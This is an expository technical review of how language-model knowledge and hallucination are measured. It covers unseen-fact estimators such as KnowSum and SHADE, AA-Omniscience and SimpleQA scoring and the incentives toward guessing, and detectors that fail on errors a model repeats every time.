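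The models rank differently by estimated total than by observed count. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than the newer ChatGPT-4o but has a lower estimated total, because a smaller share of its theorems were rare. Li and colleagues find the lower estimate plausible, since ChatGPT-4o was trained on more text. DeepSeek-V3 named fewer diseases than Gemini 1.5 Flash but has a much higher estimated total.

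The observed counts clearly need some correction. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times, about once per list, but named only 100 different theorems in total. It surely knew more theorems but kept repeating the same ones. The models may also have produced different numbers of lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's four most frequent theorems each appear about 5,000 times, which suggests it produced only about 5,000 lists.

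### Extrapolating a hundredfold

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. Over 100 random splits, the predictions closely matched the actual counts. This is good evidence that the method works for t up to 3, but the published totals use t = 100. The theory of Orlitsky and colleagues covers t up to about log n, which is about 13 for 600,000 names.

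Even a limit of 13 is too high, because the 20 names in a list are not independent draws. ChatGPT-4o named the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times in 30,000 lists. Independent draws with the same overall frequencies would leave that theorem out of about a third of the lists. Treating each list as one draw lowers the limit to about 10.

Li and colleagues chose 100 because their estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. But the formula makes every estimate level off, whatever the model knows. It uses only items seen up to k times, where k is 6, 8 or 10, and multiplies each count by a weight. For k = 8 the weights are:

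| Times seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at t = 100 | 7.7 | −26.4 | 52.4 | −65.2 | 52.0 | −25.9 | 7.4 | −0.9 |
| Weight as t grows without limit | 8 | −28 | 56 | −70 | 56 | −28 | 8 | −1 |

The weights at t = 100 are already close to their limits, so further querying can hardly change the prediction. The curve would flatten at the same point even if a model knew a million obscure theorems.

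Even with smoothing, small chance differences in the counts can change the estimate greatly. Suppose the numbers of items seen one to eight times are 200, 90, 55, 40, 30, 25, 20 and 18. The formula predicts about 470 new items. If ten of the items seen three times had come up only twice, the prediction would fall by nearly 790, to below zero. A similar effect may explain why Qwen2.5-7B's estimated total of 763 diseases exactly equals its observed count. It seems unlikely that 3,000 lists included every disease the model could name.

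Some of the estimates contradict each other:

- Mistral 7B has an estimated total of 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.
- DeepSeek-V3 has 241 theorems, but only 203 mathematical concepts, a category that includes theorems.
- Gemini 1.5 Flash has 515 theorems and 478 concepts.

At least one figure in each pair is wrong, because a part cannot be larger than the whole. Mistral's two figures differ by 447 diseases, while ChatGPT-4o leads ChatGPT-3.5 by only 125 theorems, so the new ranking is weak evidence about which model knows more.

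The seen knowledge ratio can also depend more on k than on the model. In another experiment, nine models answered 340 biomedical questions, and Li and colleagues counted the subject keywords attached to the source documents for each correct answer. If every keyword appeared exactly once, the formula would give a ratio of 14.7% for k = 6, 11.6% for k = 8 and 9.6% for k = 10. The actual ratios were 15% for both models with k = 6, 12% to 14% for the six with k = 8, and 10% for the one with k = 10. The apparent finding that the models' answers show little more than a tenth of their knowledge therefore comes almost entirely from the choice of k.

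A different estimator might do better. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, sampled 60 of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and predicted how many new words would appear in others. Their method fits a distribution of word probabilities to the counts, and its predictions were closer to the true number than the smoothed estimator's, especially when t was 1 or more. However, they gave it an existing estimate of Shakespeare's total vocabulary, and no such estimate exists for a chatbot's knowledge.

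### Prompts, duplicates and false entries

Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the observed count and the estimated total. So did allowing the model to choose unlikely words and raising the temperature, which makes the output more random. The choice of k made little difference to the theorem estimates. In an experiment on imagined jobs and uses of language models, where no catalogue exists, they merged answers with similar meanings. Six of the models had ratios of 20% to 25% under all four merging thresholds, but the counts may still have varied, because both can rise or fall together without changing the ratio.

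The amount a model knows should not depend on the prompt, so KnowSum must be measuring something narrower. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies a similar estimate and notes that it covers only what one particular sampling process has not yet drawn. Recall tests by Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may never list an obscure theorem but still answer a question about it correctly. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that naming a theorem is much easier than understanding it.

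Mistakes in merging duplicates have a large effect on the prediction. With k = 8, a missed duplicate that appears once adds 1 to the observed count and 7.7 to the prediction. Ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in reading the samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, which inflates the estimated population.

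False entries cause a similar problem. The checking program accepted "List of Theorems" 574 times and "Theorem" 279 times from Mistral 7B, presumably because it found pages with those titles. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) show mathematically why this problem grows as a search goes on. New true items become scarcer, so even a small rate of wrongly accepted answers can eventually let in more false items than true ones. Suppose the next 10,000 answers contain 10 new theorems and 1,000 invented names. A checker that wrongly accepts 2% of invented names would add 20 false entries to the 10 real ones. Most of the false entries would appear only once, so some of the estimated "unseen knowledge" could be falsehoods the model has not yet produced.

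### Counting falsehoods instead

KnowSum discards false answers, but running the same counting steps on them would estimate how many distinct falsehoods a model has yet to produce. No published study appears to have done this.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are false. Of the distinct falsehoods, 400 appear once and 100 appear twice. Chao's formula estimates at least 400²/(2 × 100) = 800 unseen falsehoods. The Good–Turing argument also works for false answers alone, so the chance that the next answer is a falsehood the model has not yet produced is about 400/10,000, or 4%.

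Simple counting gives the overall error rate of 10%. The reversed method divides that 10% into about 6 percentage points of repeated falsehoods and 4 points of new ones. If a developer could correct every falsehood found so far without changing anything else, about 4% of answers would still be false. The 4% figure is more useful than the 800, which is only a minimum, because the number of possible falsehoods is practically unlimited.

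The nearest published work, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), estimates a probability of this kind for types of failure. It used 5,001 real sessions with AI coding agents. A language model identified and described the failures, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 types. Their method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a new type of failure. It works like a series of bets that new types have become rare. Each session without a new type increases the winnings, and large winnings are evidence that new types are rare. A developer can check the limit after every session and stop testing when it is low enough, and the limit remains valid.

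It took an average of 3,045 labelled sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%. In another version, a cheap program labelled the sessions and a more reliable source checked some of its labels. That version needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. In this experiment the "reliable" labels also came from a language model, so the results do not include the cost of human checking.

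Applying the method to individual falsehoods would require several things that KnowSum lacks:

- **A way to separate false answers from unconfirmed ones.** KnowSum discards a real theorem if none of its three sources has it, and this is most likely for obscure theorems. Mistral 7B's counts imply that the program accepted only about 17,000 of the 600,000 names requested. The rest could include invented names, badly formatted answers and names the model never supplied.
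- **A rule for deciding when two falsehoods are the same.** A real theorem has a web page that connects its different names, but an invented one doesn't. If every variant of an invented name counts separately, there will be far too many singletons.
- **A random sample of users' questions.** Falsehoods in lists of theorems say little about the mistakes users will encounter.
- **A record of hedging.** Without it, the count includes errors that the model signalled.

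Grouping falsehoods by type would make the second task easier. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of recurring failure types grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, but notes that the measurement needed to test this is missing. However, a count of types would hide much of what matters for rare facts, because a single type, such as inventing dates of birth, can produce a different falsehood for every obscure person.

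### SHADE: unseen answers to one question

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to a single question. Its method, SHADE, can use as few as five answers to estimate how many distinct meanings a model would express if asked the question many times. A large number suggests that the model is uncertain.

SHADE builds on *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025). They found that the detector of Farquhar and colleagues underestimates uncertainty when it has only a few answers, because it ignores meanings that have not yet come up. If three of five answers share a meaning and the other two each have a meaning of their own, the Good–Turing missing mass is 2/5, or 40%. Dividing the three observed meanings by the remaining 60% gives an estimate of five meanings in total. If all five answers differ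 in meaning, the missing mass is 100% and the calculation fails because it divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore add a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers imply one another, and use the larger of the two.

Pan and colleagues use a gentler formula for the missing mass:

missing mass ≈ (f₁/n)·(1 − 2.08/n^0.7) + 4.1·f₂/n^1.7

For the five answers, f₁ is 2 and f₂ is 0, so the missing mass is about 13%. If the missing mass counts as low, SHADE multiplies it by the second estimate and adds the result to the number of observed meanings. With a second estimate of 2.5, that gives 3 + 0.13 × 2.5 = 3.3, and a small-sample correction raises the total to 3.5. When the missing mass is high, SHADE instead starts from a smooth version of the larger of the two estimates.

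Pan and colleagues tested SHADE against the number of meanings found in 100 answers. With five answers, SHADE was off by 2.9 meanings on average, compared with 4.2 for counting the observed meanings. With 50 answers, the average errors fell to 1.1 and 1.5. The true errors are probably larger, because some meanings may not appear even in 100 answers.

Counting meanings more accurately did not always make it easier to identify wrong answers. With five answers, SHADE's average AUROC was 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 of a simple entropy score. With ten, SHADE stayed at 0.69 and the simple score reached 0.70. A wide range of meanings is not necessarily a sign of error, because a question can have many right answers. One of the test sets McCabe and colleagues used includes questions with up to 722 acceptable answers. Answers that all share one meaning can also be wrong, because a model may repeat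 the same mistake every time.

Estimates from small samples of answers are unreliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) works through 15 answers to a question about which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers have six meanings, three of which appear once and two twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/15, or 20%, close to the example's assumed true value of 21%. If one of the eight answers naming Saudi Arabia had named a new country instead, the estimate would have been 27%. The number of unseen meanings is even harder to estimate. Chao's formula gives a minimum of 2.25, while the example assumes 21.

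## AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA: what benchmarks report about confident errors

KnowSum lets the model choose the facts, so its counts don't give an error rate for the questions people ask. A benchmark gives an error rate on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Two prominent factual benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA, record wrong answers separately from abstentions.

### How AA-Omniscience works

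Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The researchers chose domains where people increasingly use language models and where precise facts matter. Together, the six domains account for 44% of US wages.

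A program that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the AA-Omniscience questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. Each question had to have a single short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The program made vague questions more specific, for example by specifying that a contract-law case was a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded questions it could not fix, including one about how much copper a mine would produce at a given price. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer. They tested each one on models from many leading developers and used the results to keep the final set difficult.

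The model answers without documents or tools. The prompt asks for only the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades the reply. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton. The grader should mark 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

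A reply that admits ignorance but suggests two possible names also counts as not attempted. "Incorrect" therefore nearly means a confident error, though it also includes some answers that are only imprecise. For instance, if the answer key gives a software version as 1.5.0, the grader should mark "1.5" as incorrect.

### Three scores and what they divide by

Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions. The three scores are:

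accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes every question the model got right. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* warned readers that this did not mean 91% of all its answers were false.

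Only three of the 36 models at launch had a net score above zero. This table shows four of the 36. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from accuracy and hallucination rate, except for Claude 4.1 Opus, where they are calculated from accuracy and net score.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
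| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 48% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% |

The 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in the table and the fewest wrong answers per question, but when it answered, it was more likely to be wrong than any of the other three models. Someone might prefer Haiku if a program handles every abstention, but not if they need answers.

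A model that abstained on every question would get a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth at launch. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. Guessing would then raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above 33%, rather than 50%, which would encourage more guesses.

### The leading models in December 2026

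Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Out of 100 questions, it therefore gets 79 right and about 79 − 67 = 12 wrong, and it abstains or answers partially on the other nine. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it doesn't get right, is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

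The best-scoring model gives wrong answers to only 12% of the questions. But because it fails on only 21% of them, more than half of its failures are wrong answers rather than abstentions. As accuracy rises, a few errors can make up a large share of the remaining failures.

A hallucination rate of 57% doesn't prove that the model is overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated model can have the same rate. Suppose a calibrated model answers 91 out of 100 questions, each with an 87% chance of being right, and abstains on the other nine. It will get about 79 right and 12 wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 12 out of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 57%.

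The hallucination rate can even rise when a model learns something. If Fable 5.2 replaced one of its nine abstentions with a right answer, it would have 12 errors among 20 failures, and its rate would rise to 60%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall ranking of models, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra right answer would add 0.10 points and the higher hallucination rate would subtract about 0.14, so the model's overall score would fall slightly.

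Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that benchmarks showed it to be the least likely to hallucinate. A 4% rate means at most four wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever the accuracy. If the model got 60 questions right, for example, it would get about 1.6 of the other 40 wrong, and fewer than 3% of its answers would be false.

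A low rate is less impressive in a model that knows very little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. If it got only 5 questions in 100 right, it would get 8% of the other 95 wrong, or 7.6 questions, and about 60% of its answers would be false. The most useful figure for estimating confident errors is the number of wrong answers per question asked. None of the three scores gives this directly, but readers can calculate it from the accuracy and either of the other two.

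### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a benchmark reports only accuracy, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, and a lucky guess scores a point. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 factual questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then again with an instruction to guess if unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
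|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Its extra guesses added almost ten wrong answers for every right one. A developer who trained GPT-5-mini to guess like this would raise its accuracy by about six percentage points and its error rate by 56 points.

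More subtle grading can still favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A reply of "I don't know" may therefore score below a partly invented answer.

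Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports calibration error, but this doesn't replace a count of confident errors. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks include their scoring rules in the instructions to the model, and they tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise.

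When scoring was not mentioned, the safeguard reduced both right and wrong answers. Both amounts can be calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1, because the difference between those scores is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
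| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check turns every flagged answer into an abstention. It caught about two-thirds of the errors from the first three models and about one-third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. It may have caught a smaller share of Claude's errors because Claude already abstained on about a third of the questions, so its remaining errors were probably made with higher confidence. The check cannot catch a wrong answer that a model gives both times.

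The check also removed some right answers, from about 8% of them for Claude to 27% for Grok 4. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who wants to rank high on an accuracy leaderboard has a reason to leave the check out, even though it removes far more wrong answers than right ones.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, expressed as partial credit for abstaining. Credit of 50%, 75% or 90% creates the same incentives as a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the credit rose, and the check now improved the score at every penalty. It helped slightly even with no penalty, where the instructions were never to abstain and the check picked the better of the model's two answers.

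Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, each model was told to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, but a negative score means that over a quarter of its answers were wrong. At a penalty of 9, the threshold was 90% and over a tenth were wrong. A calibrated model that followed the rule could do this badly only by chance, which is unlikely with 4,326 questions. These scores are therefore clear evidence of overconfidence, which a high hallucination rate is not.

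Stated penalties are good for testing whether a model can adjust to the stakes, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely mention a confidence threshold. The AA-Omniscience prompt sets no numerical penalty, but it also differs from most real questions because it encourages abstention. An error rate measured under one instruction may be far from the rate under another, even on identical questions. In the SimpleQA comparison, changing the instruction moved GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers from 21% to 77%.

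### What the questions are a sample of

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, so if a model gets 12% wrong, the 95% margin of error is only about 1.2 percentage points either way. But that margin applies to questions like those in the benchmark, which are not a random sample of the questions people ask or of rare facts.

Selecting harder questions for a benchmark raises a model's measured error rate. Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 expert questions wrong, a rate of 5%. If the benchmark's makers discard 6,000 questions that every model they tested, including this one, got right, the same 500 errors fall among 4,000 questions, and the rate rises to 12.5%.

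Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. It removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models scored lower as a result. The best net score has risen from 4.8 at launch to 67 now, but the two scores come from different question sets. Since the newer set is harder, the real improvement is probably larger than the difference suggests.

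A question's difficulty is an unreliable guide to how rare the fact is. A model may miss an exact figure in a widely copied manual, or correctly guess which country an obscure village is in. Estimating errors on rare facts requires sorting the questions by how often each fact appears in text or how often people ask for it. Reweighting the results can then correct for a shortage of rare facts in the benchmark, but not for kinds of fact it leaves out.

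Each question must have one clear answer from an authoritative source. A date of death that appears only in one local obituary is therefore unlikely to be in the material that GPT-5 turned into questions, and a fact on which two parish records disagree would be rejected as ambiguous. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British. These choices make grading more reliable but exclude many of the facts that are hardest to check.

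Estimates quickly become imprecise when the results are divided into smaller groups. With 3,000 questions on 42 topics, the average topic has about 71. If a model gets 12% of those wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 22%. Differences between subjects may well matter, since at launch one model led in law, another in business and a third in health.

Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private to prevent developers from training on them. For 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. A model trained on the public questions should score noticeably higher on them than on the private ones, so comparing the two scores is a useful check for leaks. The comparison can't reveal gaps in what the benchmark covers, because both sets of questions come from the same process. If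 that process never produces questions about village records, for example, the public and private scores will still match.

The match in the first version was also partly deliberate, because Jackson and colleagues selected the public questions so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set.

### Questions about things that do not exist

One way around the shortage of checkable rare facts is to ask about invented subjects. Nobody has to research the right answer, because any claim to know something is false, and researchers can make up as many subjects as they like. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, did this with 200 made-up names of microbes, 50 of each kind:

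- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Pseudobacterium coli"

In a test on the website of Germany's Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, 57 models had to rate their knowledge of each microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the prompt also let the model answer that it had no information. The best models rated their knowledge as intermediate or extensive for at most 0.5% of the made-up microbes, and the weakest did so for about 65%. Counting "limited" ratings as well gives a range of 0.5% to 92%. That range is harder to interpret, because "limited" was the lowest rating available in the version without a "no information" option.

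The large gap between models is good evidence that some of them can recognize when a name is unfamiliar, at least when asked directly about their knowledge. The test does not measure how often they invent facts, since they only have to give a label. A model might claim no knowledge of "Escherichia phantasmus" but still answer when a user asks what temperature it grows at.

A model could also get a perfect score by denying all knowledge of every microbe, real or not. Münch and colleagues therefore also asked about thousands of real species and compared the claimed level of knowledge with the number of Google results for each name. A well-calibrated model should claim more knowledge of *Escherichia coli* than of a species that few pages mention. Search results are a rough measure of how much a model could have learned, but the comparison would identify a model that denies everything.

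Real but obscure subjects are probably harder for a model than invented ones. An invented name does not appear in the training text, whereas a real one may be familiar enough to prompt an answer but not a correct one. Calderon and colleagues found many facts that models had encoded but could not recall, a failure that invented subjects cannot reproduce. A model that abstains on all 200 fake microbes might still confidently give the wrong growth temperature for a real bacterium that appears in only three papers.

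## Errors a model repeats every time, and the detectors that miss them

A benchmark's answer key lets its makers count wrong answers, but chatbot users have no key and need a detector to catch errors. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as a different answer on each attempt. They do badly on errors that a model repeats every time, and such errors are common.

### Four kinds of detector

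The detectors that need the least computation use the probabilities the model gave to the *tokens* (words or parts of words) in its answer before choosing them. Tan and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer and treat a low average as a sign of error. Another kind of detector gives the model the question and its answer, prompts it to label the answer true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as a measure of confidence.

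Other detectors measure disagreement among several answers, as the semantic entropy of Farquhar and colleagues does. The simplest version of the formula is

entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × ln p)

where each group contains the answers with one meaning and p is its share of all the answers. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree it is zero, and if all ten differ it is 2.30.

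The last kind of detector is a *probe*, a small classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally while processing an answer. Tan and colleagues trained theirs on answers already labeled right or wrong. A probe takes little compute to run, but someone has to label the answers first, which is hard when the facts are rare. The other kinds need labels only for choosing a threshold.

### Errors that survive fifteen more attempts

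Tan and colleagues recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. If the original answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a *self-consistent error*. They called every other error inconsistent. They tested each detector twice, once with only self-consistent errors and once with the same number of inconsistent ones, each time mixed with right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

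| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy does worse than guessing on self-consistent errors, but the experiment almost guarantees this. The method flags answers when samples disagree, and on these errors the samples agree. Suppose every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, and so do 90% of right answers. If each error is paired with each right answer, 90% of the pairs are ties, which count as half. In the other 10%, the right answer has the higher entropy, so the AUROC is 0.45. The other detectors do not compare samples, so their results are more informative. Even the probe, which uses the model's internal state, drops from 0.92 to 0.79.

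Errors that a model repeats every time can greatly lower the detection rate of a check for disagreement between samples. Suppose a model repeats 60 of its 100 wrong answers every time, and the check flags 90% of the other 40. The check catches 36 of the 100 errors. Drawing more samples won't help it catch the 60 repeated errors, because the new samples will give the same answers.

Larger models make fewer inconsistent errors, but Tan and colleagues found that the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. They compared five Qwen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion. If a larger model cuts inconsistent errors from 200 to 50 but still makes 60 self-consistent ones, the self-consistent share rises from 23% to 55%. A detector based on disagreement would catch a smaller share of the larger model's errors, so a detection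 rate measured on a small model may overstate how well the detector works on a larger one.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the causes may be widespread misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but they don't settle which. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the wording of the prompt instead of resampling, and its results fit the first explanation. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular myths, persisted whatever the wording, while errors on a medical benchmark looked much more like random guesses. Unlike rare facts, popular myths appear on many web pages. But a model can also repeat an error about an obscure person because one guess is much more probable than the others.

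### Adding a second model

The last row of the table shows the remedy Tan and colleagues propose. They feed the answer to a second model, train another probe on that model's internal state, and take a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raises the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. In a separate comparison, second models with only three billion parameters helped a little, and a large model from a different family helped most.

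The idea came from observing that models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This comparison favours the idea, because the Llama model is five times as large and can presumably answer many of the questions correctly.

Other evidence suggests more overlap. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, when chance would predict about five. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which was not statistically significant. These figures cover only questions that both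 models got wrong, so they don't contradict the 9.6%. They do show that agreement between different companies' models is weaker evidence of truth than it seems, though some of the shared errors may be faults in the answer key.

A second model can be used to check the first one's answers without a trained probe. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first one's answer, which requires no labelled examples. But on rare facts, the second model often can't give the right answer either. Suppose a simple check flags every answer that differs from the second model's, and the second model gets half of a set of obscure birthdays wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, the check flags about half of the first model's right answers.

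### A gap that shrinks under fairer tests

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in four models on three sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B generate one token after another, while LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B are *diffusion* models, which start with blanks and fill them in over many steps. The researchers drew three answers to each question and counted an error only if all three were wrong. They called the error a "Ghost" if at least two of the answers matched and "Flickering" otherwise. In one Ghost, LLaDA answered three times that Masahito Noto, a football player, plays baseball.

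Disagreement among the answers separated Flickering errors from right answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but the AUROCs for Ghosts were only 0.34 to 0.55. The gap between the two AUROCs was 0.35 to 0.46 in all 12 combinations of model and question set. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to score them. The sorting and scoring measures had correlations between −0.94 and −1.00.

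They therefore kept the groups fixed and scored the answers in two other ways, by how many content words the full responses shared and by how similar the responses were in meaning. The gap shrank to 0.13–0.29 for shared words and 0.08–0.26 for meaning, but remained clearly above zero in all 12 cases. This is better evidence, though both scores measure variation among the same three responses used to form the groups.

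A stricter test used 18 answers per question from LLaDA, nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. On TriviaQA, the quiz questions that Kandpal and colleagues used, the gap was about 0.3 whether measured by shared words or by meaning. On PopQA, which has a larger share of questions about obscure subjects, it was 0.07 for shared words and 0.02 for meaning. With only 50 questions per set, these figures are imprecise, but they give little support for a large gap on rare facts.

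For the diffusion models, the researchers also trained a detector that didn't compare answers. It used information about how a single answer formed, such as how early the model settled on each token. Ghosts were still harder to detect in all six tests, although the difference was statistically significant in only four. The detector's AUROCs on ghosts ranged from 0.60 to 0.79, so it detected these repeated errors better than chance.

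### Whether rare facts bring more repeated errors

The published figures can also be used to roughly compare common and rare facts. Multiplying the error rate by the share of errors that are Ghosts gives the number of repeated errors per 100 questions. The last column uses a stricter rule, under which two answers match only if each implies the other. Each cell gives the TriviaQA figure first, then the PopQA figure.

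| Model | Error rate | Ghost share of errors | Repeated errors per 100 questions | Same, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% → 50% | 67% → 65% | 19 → 32 | 12 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% → 54% | 77% → 59% | 28 → 32 | 15 → 12 |
| LLaDA 8B | 50% → 62% | 77% → 65% | 39 → 40 | 22 → 12 |
| Dream 7B | 50% → 61% | 30% → 16% | 15 → 10 | 10 → 4 |

Under the original rule, Ghosts make up a smaller share of errors on PopQA, but three of the four models make more repeated errors per question because they make more errors overall. Under the stricter rule, Qwen and LLaDA instead make fewer repeated errors per question. Neither rule is clearly right, because the original can match answers that share words but differ in meaning, while the stricter one can separate answers that name the same wrong sport but add different details. The increases for Qwen and LLaDA under the original rule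 are also small enough to be due to chance. Only Llama's increase is large under both rules.

Even Llama's increase may not consist entirely of confident errors. One of its Ghosts on PopQA is a question about the religion of St George's Cathedral. Llama replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and it could not tell which one was meant. This sensible reply is graded as a repeated error. PopQA has many such questions because its templates often leave out details that would identify the subject. In another, the expected answer to who composed "Hello" is Masaharu Fukuyama, but the question doesn't specify which song of that title is meant.

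The data do not show whether repeated errors are more common on rare facts, because all four models are small and TriviaQA and PopQA differ in much more than rarity. The errors were also sorted using only three answers per question. When Darshan and colleagues used 18 answers for LLaDA, about a fifth of its errors changed groups. The definition of a repeated error is also loose. A wrong answer with a 60% chance of appearing on each attempt has a 65% chance of appearing at least twice in three attempts, but less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing 15 times in a row. The Ghost shares are therefore not comparable with the self-consistent errors of Tan and colleagues.

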